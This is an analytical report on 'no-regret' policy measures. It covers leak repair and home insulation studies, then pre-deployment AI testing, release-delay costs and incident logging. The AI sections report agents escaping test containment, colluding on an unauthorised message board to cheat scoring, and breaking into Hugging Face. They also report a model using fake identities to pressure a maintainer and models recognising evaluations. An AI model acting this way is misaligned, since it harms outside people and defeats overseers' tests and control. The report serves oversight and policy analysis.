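The first round of repairs is no-regret because it costs 20 and saves 25 in treatment and pumping, even before counting the shortages it prevents, which would have cost 0, 10 or 40. The second round saves just as much water but costs 60, because the company has already fixed the easy leaks, so it fails in two of the three futures. "Leakage reduction" is therefore too vague to pass or fail without specifying how much of it the company does.

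The reservoir costs 300 and prevents shortages worth 0, 200 or 900, depending on the future. If the company waits until it knows which future it faces, it builds only in the dry one, after 150 in shortages that an earlier reservoir would have prevented. The largest regret is therefore 150 for waiting and 300 for building now. Waiting would have the larger regret if shortages during the wait cost more than 300, which might happen because reservoirs take a long time to plan and build. Buying the land early could shorten the wait at modest cost.

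Lopez (2011) came to a similar conclusion about real storage options. Extra capacity brought no advantage in the near term. Planners might need it eventually, but they could wait and review the plan. *Simplified real options analysis for climate change adaptation* (2024), from New Zealand's Deep South Challenge research programme, describes the same trade-off in general terms. Waiting can help people avoid building too much or too little, but they go without the benefits of the investment in the meantime.

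### How analysts appraise low-regret options

Watkiss (2015) recommends appraising early low-regret options with conventional cost-benefit analysis, because most of their benefits come soon and depend little on the climate. For distant decisions under uncertainty, analysts can instead use real options analysis, which estimates the value of keeping options open. The *Technical Policy Briefing Notes*, a set of guides to appraisal methods, reserve it for major projects.

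A simpler method is cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares the cost of different ways to reach one target, such as saving a litre of water. According to the *Technical Policy Briefing Notes*, it is most useful for near-term work, especially for finding low-regret and no-regret options. But it handles uncertainty poorly, and analysts who use it often leave out non-technical measures such as training staff.

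That omission matters because non-technical measures are among the most popular. Watkiss and Cimato (2016) found that experts widely recommend research, training and stronger institutions as early low-regret priorities, even though their benefits are particularly hard to quantify. One way to quantify the benefits of research is to estimate the value of information, meaning how much better a decision becomes once people know more. Suppose the water company could learn from a £10 million study today which future is coming. In the dry future it would build at once and gain 600 instead of 450, so the study would be worth 140 after its cost. In the other two futures the company would have waited anyway and the study would lose 10, so even very good research can be low-regret without being no-regret.

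A cost-benefit analysis is only as reliable as its forecast of benefits. Home insulation is a good test of those forecasts because energy companies record how much energy every household uses.

### The Michigan experiment

*Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) studied the Weatherization Assistance Program, the largest home energy efficiency programme in the United States. It has given free insulation, draught-proofing and new furnaces to more than 7 million low-income households since 1976. Before any work starts, an auditor enters the details of the house into a computer model, and the programme pays only for energy-saving measures whose projected savings at least equal their cost.

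The researchers could not stop eligible households from applying, so they randomised which ones were encouraged to apply. They chose about a quarter of 34,161 apparently eligible Michigan households at random. A canvassing firm visited and telephoned these households, told them about the programme and helped with the paperwork. The researchers then compared the two groups' gas and electricity use, using records from 28,888 households.

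Encouragement raised the share of homes that received the work from about 1% to about 6%. Because homes were assigned to the groups at random, any difference in average energy use should have come from the extra 5% of homes. For example, a 1% fall in the encouraged group's average would mean a 20% fall in those extra homes (1% divided by 5%). The study's estimate was about 20%, which is a useful saving for a poor family but far less than the saving projected in the audits.

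| Average per home | Projected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved each year (million BTU) | 56 | 17 |
| Money saved each year | $653 | $233 |
| Lifetime savings, discounted at 3% a year | $9,810 | $2,920 |

The work cost $4,585 per home. Fowlie and colleagues estimated the lifetime savings at $2,349, about half the cost, in their central case of a 6% discount rate and a 16-year lifespan. Even the most generous of the nine combinations of discount rate and lifespan they tried gave only about $3,460. A family that paid for the work with its own money would have earned a return of −2.3% a year.

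The 20% figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 8 percentage points, because encouragement led so few households to take part. The researchers also compared applicants who received the work with applicants who did not, and found savings of only 8–10%. That comparison is more vulnerable to hidden differences between the groups, but it gives no reason to think the experiment understated the savings.

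### Comfort, health and carbon

The programme may have had benefits besides lower bills. Families might have used some of the savings to keep their homes warmer, which economists call the rebound effect. To check, surveyors visited homes on cold days, read 899 thermostats and measured the temperature in 688 homes. The insulated homes were about two-thirds of a degree Fahrenheit warmer, a difference that could be due to chance, and their thermostats were set slightly lower. Fowlie and colleagues valued the extra warmth at no more than $2 a year. They didn't count the comfort of having fewer draughts at the same temperature. That comfort would have to be worth about $220 a year, nearly as much as the energy saved, to close the gap between costs and savings.

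Health could matter more. An evaluation for the US Department of Energy estimated that the reduction in deaths from a typical retrofit was worth nearly $5,000, more than twice the gap. Fowlie and colleagues reject this figure. The evaluation asked in a survey whether anyone in the home had needed medical attention because of heat or cold, then used a series of assumptions to estimate deaths from the answers. It also left out the cost of increased radon and formaldehyde indoors. These objections are strong, but the experiment did not measure health, so it cannot rule out a smaller benefit.

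Adding the climate benefit, valued at the $38 per ton of carbon dioxide that the government used at the time, raises the family's return from −2.3% to roughly zero. The return to society as a whole is worse, at −7.8%, because part of each family's saving comes from paying less towards pipes and power lines, and other customers have to cover those costs. At a 3% discount rate, the programme cost about $200 for each ton of carbon dioxide it avoided. On these numbers, it is worthwhile if a ton does more damage than that. But a no-regret measure has to be worth its cost even if the climate damage never happens.

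### Why the projections were too high

In *Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs* (2021), Christensen, Francisco and colleagues examined why savings fell short of projections in the same federal programme in Illinois. Using energy records from more than 9,800 homes, they trained a machine-learning model on data from before the upgrades to predict how much energy each home would have used without them. The audits had projected average savings of 29%, but the actual figure was 15%.

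They then estimated the most that each possible cause could explain. Errors linked to particular measures in the engineering model accounted for up to 41% of the gap, uneven workmanship for up to 43%, and the rebound effect for up to 6%. These are upper limits and can overlap, so they do not add up to a full explanation. Wall insulation was the largest source of model error. The engineering model did not use past energy bills. For some homes with low energy use, it overestimated consumption before the work more than fivefold, and so overestimated how much energy they could save.

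The selection rule probably makes such errors worse. A programme that funds every measure with projected savings above its cost will fund many whose savings the model overestimated and reject some whose savings it underestimated. The funded measures will then tend to save less than projected, even if the model is right on average.

Results also varied widely between homes. In about 42% of the Illinois homes, the energy-related benefits exceeded the cost, so a smaller, better-targeted programme might be worth its cost. The problem extends beyond these two states and beyond insulation. *Energy Efficiency Delivers Lower than Expected Savings*, from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, draws on similar findings from schools and from an appliance replacement scheme in Mexico.

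Britain has had a worse failure of workmanship. The National Audit Office's *Energy efficiency installations under the Energy Company Obligation* (2025) examined two schemes in which energy suppliers pay for insulation and recover the money through customers' bills. From audits of 758 projects, officials estimated that 98% of homes given external wall insulation under the schemes, and 29% of those given internal wall insulation, had major faults. Many of the faults let in water or created a risk of mould, and 6% of the external installations posed an immediate risk to health or safety.

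Officials expected the larger scheme to save each household up to £450 a year. Repairing faulty external insulation before major damage occurs usually costs £5,000 to £18,000, or 11 to 40 years of those savings. In the worst known case, repairing damp, mould and rot cost more than £250,000. Installers are liable for the repairs, so households should not have to pay, but the repairs are still a cost of the measure.

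In comparable audits of two other government schemes, only 12% of external wall insulation had major faults. This difference suggests that how the work is organised matters as much as the technology. The National Audit Office describes poor skills, confusion over standards, installers cutting corners, and a quality system that operated at arm's length from government and gave no warning of the scale of the problem until late 2024. In National Energy Action's *NAO report into ECO installation failures response* (2025), the fuel-poverty charity's chief executive replied that correctly fitted insulation can give people warm, safe and healthy homes. He may well be right, but an assessor has to judge insulation as it is likely to be installed.

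### Why has nobody done it already?

If a measure is worthwhile in every future, it is odd that people have not already adopted it. In energy policy this puzzle is called the efficiency gap. The usual explanation is that people lack information, cannot borrow the money, or work within institutions that reward the wrong choice. A landlord who pays for insulation, for instance, may see all the savings go to the tenant. Watkiss lists similar barriers to climate adaptation, including market, governance and policy failures and behavioural barriers.

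The rival answer is that people had good reasons to say no, and the analyst left out a cost or overestimated a benefit. The two answers lead to different policies. If people lack information or money, a government can supply it and everyone gains, but if the measure was never worth its cost, a subsidy only moves the loss to taxpayers or other customers.

The Michigan experiment offers some evidence for each. A return of −2.3% is enough on its own to explain why homeowners rarely pay for this kind of work. It does not explain why so many families turned down thousands of dollars' worth of free work. Obstacles clearly mattered in the free program. Applicants had to produce utility bills, proof of earnings, property deeds and social security cards for everyone in the home, and help with the process raised the share who applied from 2% to about 15%. Even so, only about 6% of the group offered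 help had the work done. Some households may have been ineligible or given up during the long process, and others may have expected little benefit.

Removing an obstacle also costs money. The encouragement campaign cost about $1,050 for each additional home that received the work. Adding this raises the cost per home to about $5,600, and the central estimate of the savings covers only 42% of that. An analyst who blames an obstacle should therefore say what it is, estimate the cost of removing it, and repeat the test with that cost included.

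The same questions apply to leaks. A water company may leave a leak alone for the sound reason that repairing it would cost more than the water is worth. Or it may do so because it would pay for the whole repair while part of the benefit would go to other people, such as those who fish in a fuller river. The repair could then pass the test for society but fail it for the company, and it might be justified to pay the company to fix the leak or require it to.

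### How the label became a rule of thumb

Preston, Mustelin and Maloney (2013), in *Climate adaptation heuristics and the science/policy divide*, suspected that researchers had stopped questioning the idea. They searched writing on climate adaptation from 2003 to 2012 for phrases such as "no regrets", "low regrets" and "win-win". Of the 108 documents they found, 71 endorsed the approach and 3 criticised it. Most of the rest only defined it or were irrelevant.

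The count shows how rare criticism was, but it is weaker evidence that the support was thoughtless. The researchers classified short passages, so an endorsement that followed a careful analysis counted the same as a slogan. They also chose search terms that reflected the ideas they wanted to question. With the same method, though, they found as many documents criticizing as supporting another common belief, that reacting to climate change costs more than planning for it.

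The substantive objections are stronger. Writers seldom say whose regret they mean, and it is hard to think of a measure that nobody would regret. A new flood channel may benefit a town as a whole and still ruin the farmer whose land it crosses. The term "no-regret" also suggests that the money had no better use, but the test compares a measure only with the baseline.

Preston and colleagues also worry about single action bias, the tendency to lose interest in a problem after doing one thing about it. Modest measures may soon reach their limits if the climate changes a lot, and a town that has fixed its leaks may feel that it has dealt with drought and delay a larger project it needs. Preston and colleagues still encourage planners to take no-regret measures, provided that they also plan what comes next.

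### When adaptation backfires

Maladaptation is an attempt to adapt to climate change that unintentionally causes harm. Reckien, Magnan and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the continuum between adaptation and maladaptation*, used published case studies from around the world to score 24 kinds of adaptation. Their six criteria were effects on ecosystems, greenhouse gas emissions, low-income groups, women and girls, and marginalised ethnic groups, and the potential for wider social change. Scores ran from 1 to 4, and a score below 2 meant that an option did more harm than good on these criteria. The average was 2.3, and no option was purely good or bad.

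Healthier diets and less food waste scored highest, at 3.2. Sea walls and other hard coastal defences scored 1.0. In Colombia, people had built 1,484 hard structures along the coast, mostly to protect tourist areas, and these caused substantial erosion. Water storage scored 1.8, partly because dams have often hurt marginalised groups. In China, some people living along rivers did not receive adequate compensation when new hydropower plants were built. Better water distribution scored 2.3, and Reckien and colleagues note that cutting transmission losses probably reduces electricity use. Some wheat farmers save water by covering their soil with plastic film to keep moisture in, but the film can leave microplastics behind.

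A measure can score low and still pass the no-regret test, because the criteria leave out its price and most of its direct benefit, such as the flood damage a sea wall prevents. They also put small, practical changes at the bad end of the scale for social change, so repairing a leak loses points. The scores are more useful for finding losses that might be overlooked. For example, a sea wall can look excellent to the town that builds it but badly harm the next town down the coast by cutting off the supply of sand to its beach.

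### What to check before calling a measure no-regret

An assessor can guard against optimistic forecasts by requiring projected benefits to exceed costs by a margin. Christensen and colleagues list earlier studies in which homes achieved between 38% and 73% of the projected energy savings. At 73%, a measure breaks even only if its projected benefits are about 1.4 times its cost, and at 38% they must be about 2.6 times its cost. The Michigan retrofits had a projected ratio of about 2.1, so an assessor who required 2.6 would have rejected the average retrofit. If nobody has measured the results of similar measures, the assessor can't know what margin to require, and projected benefits slightly above cost are weak evidence that a measure will break even.

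Several other checks apply to almost any measure:

- State the amount. The first round of a measure may pass and the second fail, as with the leaks.
- Judge the measure as people will deliver it, including who does the work, who inspects it and what happens when it goes wrong.
- Work out the result separately for each group that pays, benefits or suffers a side effect.
- Explain why nobody has adopted the measure already, and include the cost of removing any obstacle.
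- Compare it with waiting and with other uses of the same money.
- Decide beforehand what to measure and what result would be a reason to stop. The British government had a quality system for its insulation schemes, but it still learned of the faults only after installers had worked on tens of thousands of homes.

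## Testing models before deployment

Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before its developer releases it or uses it widely inside the company. The work varies greatly in scale. A developer can run a set of standard questions overnight. It can have hundreds of agents (copies of a model that act on their own over many steps) attack a simulated network for days. Or it can hold back the release until somebody signs off the results. As with the leak repairs, whether testing is no-regret depends on how much of it the company does and what happens afterwards.

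### What the tests measure and who runs them

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates the range. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic assessed whether the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and whether it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could do the first but not the second. Other tests measured how well the model finds and exploits software flaws, how much it speeds up AI research, and how it handles everyday requests that touch on bias or users' wellbeing.

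Outside evaluators check part of this work. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and gave an informed second opinion, well short of an audit. It relied mainly on material from Anthropic (scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee) and added a few tests of its own. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

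Government institutes form a third group. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to solve a problem such as finding protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute normally had developers' safety filters switched off and gave the agents internet access. AISI wanted to know the most a capable attacker could do with a model, which a test of the filtered public version would not show.

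All of these tests can underestimate a model's abilities. If a model completes a task, it certainly has the ability, but if it fails, it may only have needed better instructions or more time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* therefore describes a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities without writing harder tasks. According to AISI, raising the usual cap on how much computing power an agent may use also changes the ability that a test measures. A cheap test is therefore more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to find one the model doesn't have.

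### How a result changes a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* links test results to decisions through two thresholds. If a model reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If it reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards while the model is still in development. A group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework is a voluntary commitment (Fortune, 2026), so the decision to hold a model back rests with the company that would lose money by doing so.

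In practice, test results usually help decide how to release a model, not just whether to release it. Anthropic sold the September model in two forms. Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Because the model had become better at cyber tasks, Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for Fable's filters and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. An assessment should count that blocked work as a downside for users.

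In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's internal tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. SecurityWeek reported that this finding and the break-in at Hugging Face (described below) led to delays and to stronger isolation of the computers OpenAI uses to train and test models. OpenAI still released the model fairly quickly. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, dated the release to 3 September.

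### Benefits in an ordinary future and in a dangerous one

If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, a test is mostly quality control that finds faults customers would otherwise find. METR saw Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks, and on an open-ended research task the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. A firm planning to give the model such work would want to know that beforehand.

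Tests also find security flaws. Raconteur reported that AISI made 1.8 million attempts to get round the safeguards of 22 models and identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts. Every model was vulnerable to jailbreaks, which get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The testers were trying to break the models, so these figures don't measure how often a customer would meet a problem. But criminals also try to break models, and they would do so even if AI never caused a catastrophe.

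How much money this saves is unclear. The savings may be overestimated, as they were in the home insulation programmes, where auditors' forecasts were too high until somebody compared them with energy bills. None of the sources on AI testing makes an equivalent comparison, which would mean estimating how many of the faults found in testing would have surfaced soon after release and cost little to fix. Anthropic and OpenAI also already test their models extensively, so a rule requiring them to test would add only the tests they would otherwise skip.

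In a dangerous future the benefit is much larger, because a test may reveal an ability before anyone uses it for harm. The developer can then restrict access, protect the model from theft, or keep its agents away from sensitive systems. How much of this the developer can do depends on when the results arrive. On 28 September, 25 days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, AISI published an evaluation in which the model attacked simulated software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. Publication came too late to affect the launch, but the finding could still help customers and other developers.

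### What the work costs

Published figures for a developer's own testing are hard to find, but the cost can be roughly estimated. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI scanned about 40,000 past test transcripts after its July incident. They contained close to four million messages, or about 100 per transcript. Suppose a developer runs 40,000 tests of the same length on a new model, and that for each message the model reads 20,000 tokens (pieces of words) and writes 1,000. In each test, the model would then read two million tokens and write 100,000. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists public prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, each test would cost $20 and the whole set $800,000, though a developer would pay less than its own list price.

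On these assumptions, people cost more than computing. Forty specialists who each cost the company $1 million a year would add nearly $5 million over six weeks. Even if the tests needed ten times as much computing, the total would be about $13 million, so the earlier example's assumption of $20 million for testing is roughly right. Losing the research that those forty people would otherwise have done may matter more than the money, since few people can do this work.

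Either sum is small beside the cost of holding back a commercial product for weeks, which is why delay deserves its own estimate.

### Thirty days of government access

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order requires officials to create a classified set of tests for cyber abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency will determine which models qualify, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

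The framework is voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that rules out using it to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. But a legal analysis on Mondaq suggests that participation may be nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks its reputation and closer scrutiny on national security grounds. If that is right, the delay is a drawback of the framework even though no law imposes it.

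Government access has some advantages over another round of company tests. Officials can draw on secret knowledge of real attacks, and classified questions are unlikely to be in a model's training data. But every additional group with access to an unreleased model is another possible source of leaks. The order provides for protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the window could also delay access to new capabilities for companies that rely on frontier models.

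How much a 30-day government access period delays a model's release depends on when the period starts. METR (2026) dated its observations on an early version of Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, and Anthropic released the model on 9 November, 47 days later. A 30-day government review could have fitted into that gap without delaying the release, provided that officials accepted an early version and later training did not change the model much. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the access period. If a developer waits until the model is finished to give the government access, the release would be delayed by the full 30 days. The delay could be longer if trusted partners then needed time with the model before its general release.

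### What a 30-day delay costs

The following figures are assumptions for a large developer, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

- The company sells $36.5 billion of AI services a year, or $100 million a day.
- The new model raises sales by 10%, or $10 million a day.
- After paying for computing power, the company keeps 60% of the extra sales, or $6 million a day.
- For each extra dollar that users spend, they get a benefit worth two dollars, so they gain $10 million a day after paying.
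- The next model arrives on its planned date, so the company never makes up the lost days.

If 20 of the 30 days overlap with work the company would have done anyway, the real delay is only ten days.

| Real delay | Developer's lost profit | Users' lost benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 days | $60 million | $100 million | $160 million |
| 30 days | $180 million | $300 million | $480 million |

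The cost of a delay is proportional to the assumed increase in sales. A 30-day delay costs $96 million in total if the new model would raise sales by 2%, and $960 million if it would raise them by 20%.

A developer may also fear losing customers to a competitor during the delay. If 1% of its sales moved to a rival for a year, the developer would lose another $219 million in profit, more than doubling its own loss. Most of that money would go to the rival, so society would lose far less. This helps explain why a company may resist a delay that looks affordable from outside, and why it would object less if its competitors had to wait too.

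Frequent releases make a fixed delay more expensive. METR published its summaries of Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on 9 June, 1 September and 9 November, about 12 and 10 weeks apart. At that pace, a company releases nearly five models a year, and a 30-day delay takes up more than a third of the time before the next model replaces the delayed one. If the government covered all five models and each waited the full 30 days, the delays would cost about $2.4 billion a year on these assumptions.

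### Two tests that caused trouble

Testing a model can itself do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the cybersecurity skills of several models, with some safeguards reduced, when agents broke out of the environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents compromised parts of the company's own research systems and then those of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The main driver was an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

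*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) said that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated from the others, had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of the cheating. The agents had found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

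The second case happened at AISI later the same month. The institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious episode, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

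AISI acknowledged its own part in this. It had deliberately allowed internet access and had the developers' filters switched off. Nobody had told the agents not to act against real people online. Some tasks were misconfigured, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that there was no permitted solution, although similar behaviour also appeared in runs where it had everything it needed. The institute had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough.

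Anthropic found a similar problem in its own testing. In separate incidents, it told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Three experienced organisations therefore made similar mistakes.

These events exposed outsiders to risk, but they also revealed behaviour that developers and governments badly needed to know about. It is doubtful that anyone had to take that risk to learn about it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later reproduced the behaviour in simulated copies of AISI's test. Nobody may have known to build those copies without the incident, but that is a poor reason to leave the next test open to the internet.

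### Containment and its price

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. It is adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that every task has a permitted solution. These are fairly ordinary precautions, and AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations.

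OpenAI now requires any program that runs model-written code to work inside a stronger sandbox, an environment cut off from everything the program does not need. It has also divided its network so that one compromised job cannot open a path to the internet or to other internal systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes classifiers that check a model's activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators.

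OpenAI has not given a figure for the cost of meeting the new standards, but it says that doing so "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Many jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them to upgraded systems. The company prioritized moving its safety research, which suggests that safety work was delayed too.

Only part of the expense is due to testing, however. OpenAI applies the new standards to training as well, and a company that runs powerful agents on its own computers would need many of these controls even if it never tested for dangerous abilities. The controls also help against ordinary intruders.

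Containment also makes tests less realistic, a drawback that is easier to miss. AISI allowed internet access because agents needed to download tools and because a real attacker would have it. A tightly contained test may underestimate what a model can do outside it. A model may also detect that it is in an artificial environment. In April 2026 AISI put an agent in a sandbox on its research platform, and despite precautions the agent worked out the institute's name.

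### When a model suspects a test

If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, a clean result is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. The institute's December findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 make this a practical concern. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings from 凤凰网科技, reports that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, the model considered whether it might be under evaluation. The figure alone does not show that the result was wrong, because the model may have considered the possibility without acting on it.

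Anthropic has tried to measure whether awareness of a test shapes a model's real choices. Its investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript for this effect. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts passed the threshold, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the behaviour. The model might have acted better, worse or simply more cautiously. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how far to discount a good result.

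The institutions that run the tests acknowledge that models may behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. AISI said it could not rule this out when it tested in April whether Claude models would sabotage safety research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Other ways of checking models are also getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to catch an agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than expected.

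Even a flawed test can be informative. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This recommendation is well founded, because Mythos 5 often concluded for invalid reasons that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A model that can convince itself that a real person is fictional is dangerous whatever it sincerely believes, if models can be said to have beliefs.

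Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5 in comparable tests, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement.

Suppose 10% of new models have a serious hidden fault, and a test catches the fault seven times in ten and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of a fault drops from 10% to about 3%. If models often recognise the test and it catches only three faults in ten, the chance drops to about 7%. The weaker test is still informative, but managers may treat the 7% as though it were 3% or zero, and relax other safeguards.

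False reassurance can therefore make a test worse than no test. Let d be the chance that the test catches the fault, H the harm that catching it prevents, and A the extra harm that follows if the test misses the fault and the company relaxes. When the fault exists, the test helps if dH is greater than (1 − d)A. If d is 70%, A would have to be more than 2.3 times H to outweigh the benefit. If d is 30%, A would only have to be more than 43% of H, which is plausible if a clean result persuades a company to give a model free access to its systems. The company can keep A near zero by deciding beforehand that a clean result will not remove any safeguard. A weak test could then still waste money, but it would add little danger through overconfidence.

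### Three verdicts

In a light test without delay, the company runs standard tests in a closed environment while it finishes other work, and it does not drop any safeguard because of a clean result. Suppose this costs $2 million. For the developer in the delay estimate, the test would pay for itself in an ordinary future by preventing a fault that would have cost 2% of one day's sales. That seems very likely for a company of this size, so the test is no-regret compared with no testing. Requiring the test would change little about what frontier developers already do. It would matter more for a company that has skipped such tests, or that would skip them under pressure from a rival.

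**A contained test of dangerous abilities** is low-regret. In the earlier example, testing cost $20 million and broke even at about a 1% chance of catastrophe, if the only alternative was the benign future. Adding $30 million for testing's share of the containment raises the loss in the benign future to $45 million and the break-even chance to about 3%. Most people who take the danger seriously would accept that, though a firm sceptic need not. An uncontained test would not be low-regret, because the list of scenarios would have to include one in which the test itself causes the disaster, and that loss would be more than "a little".

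**A test that blocks release.** A rule that stops a release only after a bad result is different from a fixed wait for every model. Suppose one harmless model in ten fails the test by mistake, and further checks clear it after 30 days. Those false alarms cost an average of $48 million per release, a tenth of the $480 million in the table. Suppose also that the test catches a catastrophic danger seven times in ten, that a catch leads to the long pause from the earlier example, and that the test does no good when it misses. The rule then loses $63 million in the benign future, gains $2.78 billion in the catastrophic one, and breaks even at a chance of catastrophe of about 2%. If awareness of the test cuts the catch rate to three in ten, the break-even chance rises to about 5%, and the rule is arguably still low-regret.

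Applying the same test but making every model wait 30 days breaks even at about 18% when the catch rate is seven in ten and at about 41% when it is three in ten. Few people could call that low-regret. Whether the American framework is low-regret depends on when the government's 30 days begin. If they run alongside the company's own tests, the framework is close to the contained test and adds little burden. If they begin when the model is otherwise ready, it is a fixed wait, and its supporters need either a high estimate of the danger or good reason to think officials will find what the company missed.

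The false-alarm rate is the least well-supported number in this comparison. If half of all harmless models failed the test, the rule that blocks release only after a bad result would break even at about 8% instead of 2%. A developer could estimate the rate by running the test on older models that people have used widely without serious harm. This cheap experiment would do more to settle the argument than another guess about the probability of catastrophe.

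## Logging and reporting incidents

When a model does something dangerous, or nearly does, its developer can record the event in a private log, report it in confidence to an authority, or tell the public. People often call all three "incident reporting", but they have different drawbacks and fail at different points. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as an event that harmed people, property or the environment, or one that could have but didn't, which is called a near miss.

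To learn from an incident, people have to detect it, judge how serious it is (triage), find out why it happened and correct the cause. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, is a good case for judging these practices because both companies published detailed accounts of it.

### The private log

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes a sensible process. Monitoring software, employees, users, regulators or journalists may flag a possible incident. Staff decide whether it qualifies, set its severity and notify the right teams. Response teams then contain the damage, look for the root cause, make longer-term repairs and hold a retrospective "if needed". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI had already described escalation thresholds and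 on-call rotas in autumn 2025. The institute found no information about an equivalent framework at Google DeepMind.

The process did not prevent the following events, most of which come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
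| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage; responders find that agents have taken over a software server |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | A third alert; responders begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
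| 21 July | OpenAI explains its part in public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes the technical report |

Detection worked fairly well. The June responders traced the alert to the right test and noticed the message board. Triage failed because nobody connected the May observation, the June alert and the July outage, although more than six weeks passed between the first sighting and the break-in. OpenAI says the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the board or see why it mattered. They repaired the server and blocked the route the agents had used to take control of it, but within a day of the tests resuming, the agents were back on the internet by another route.

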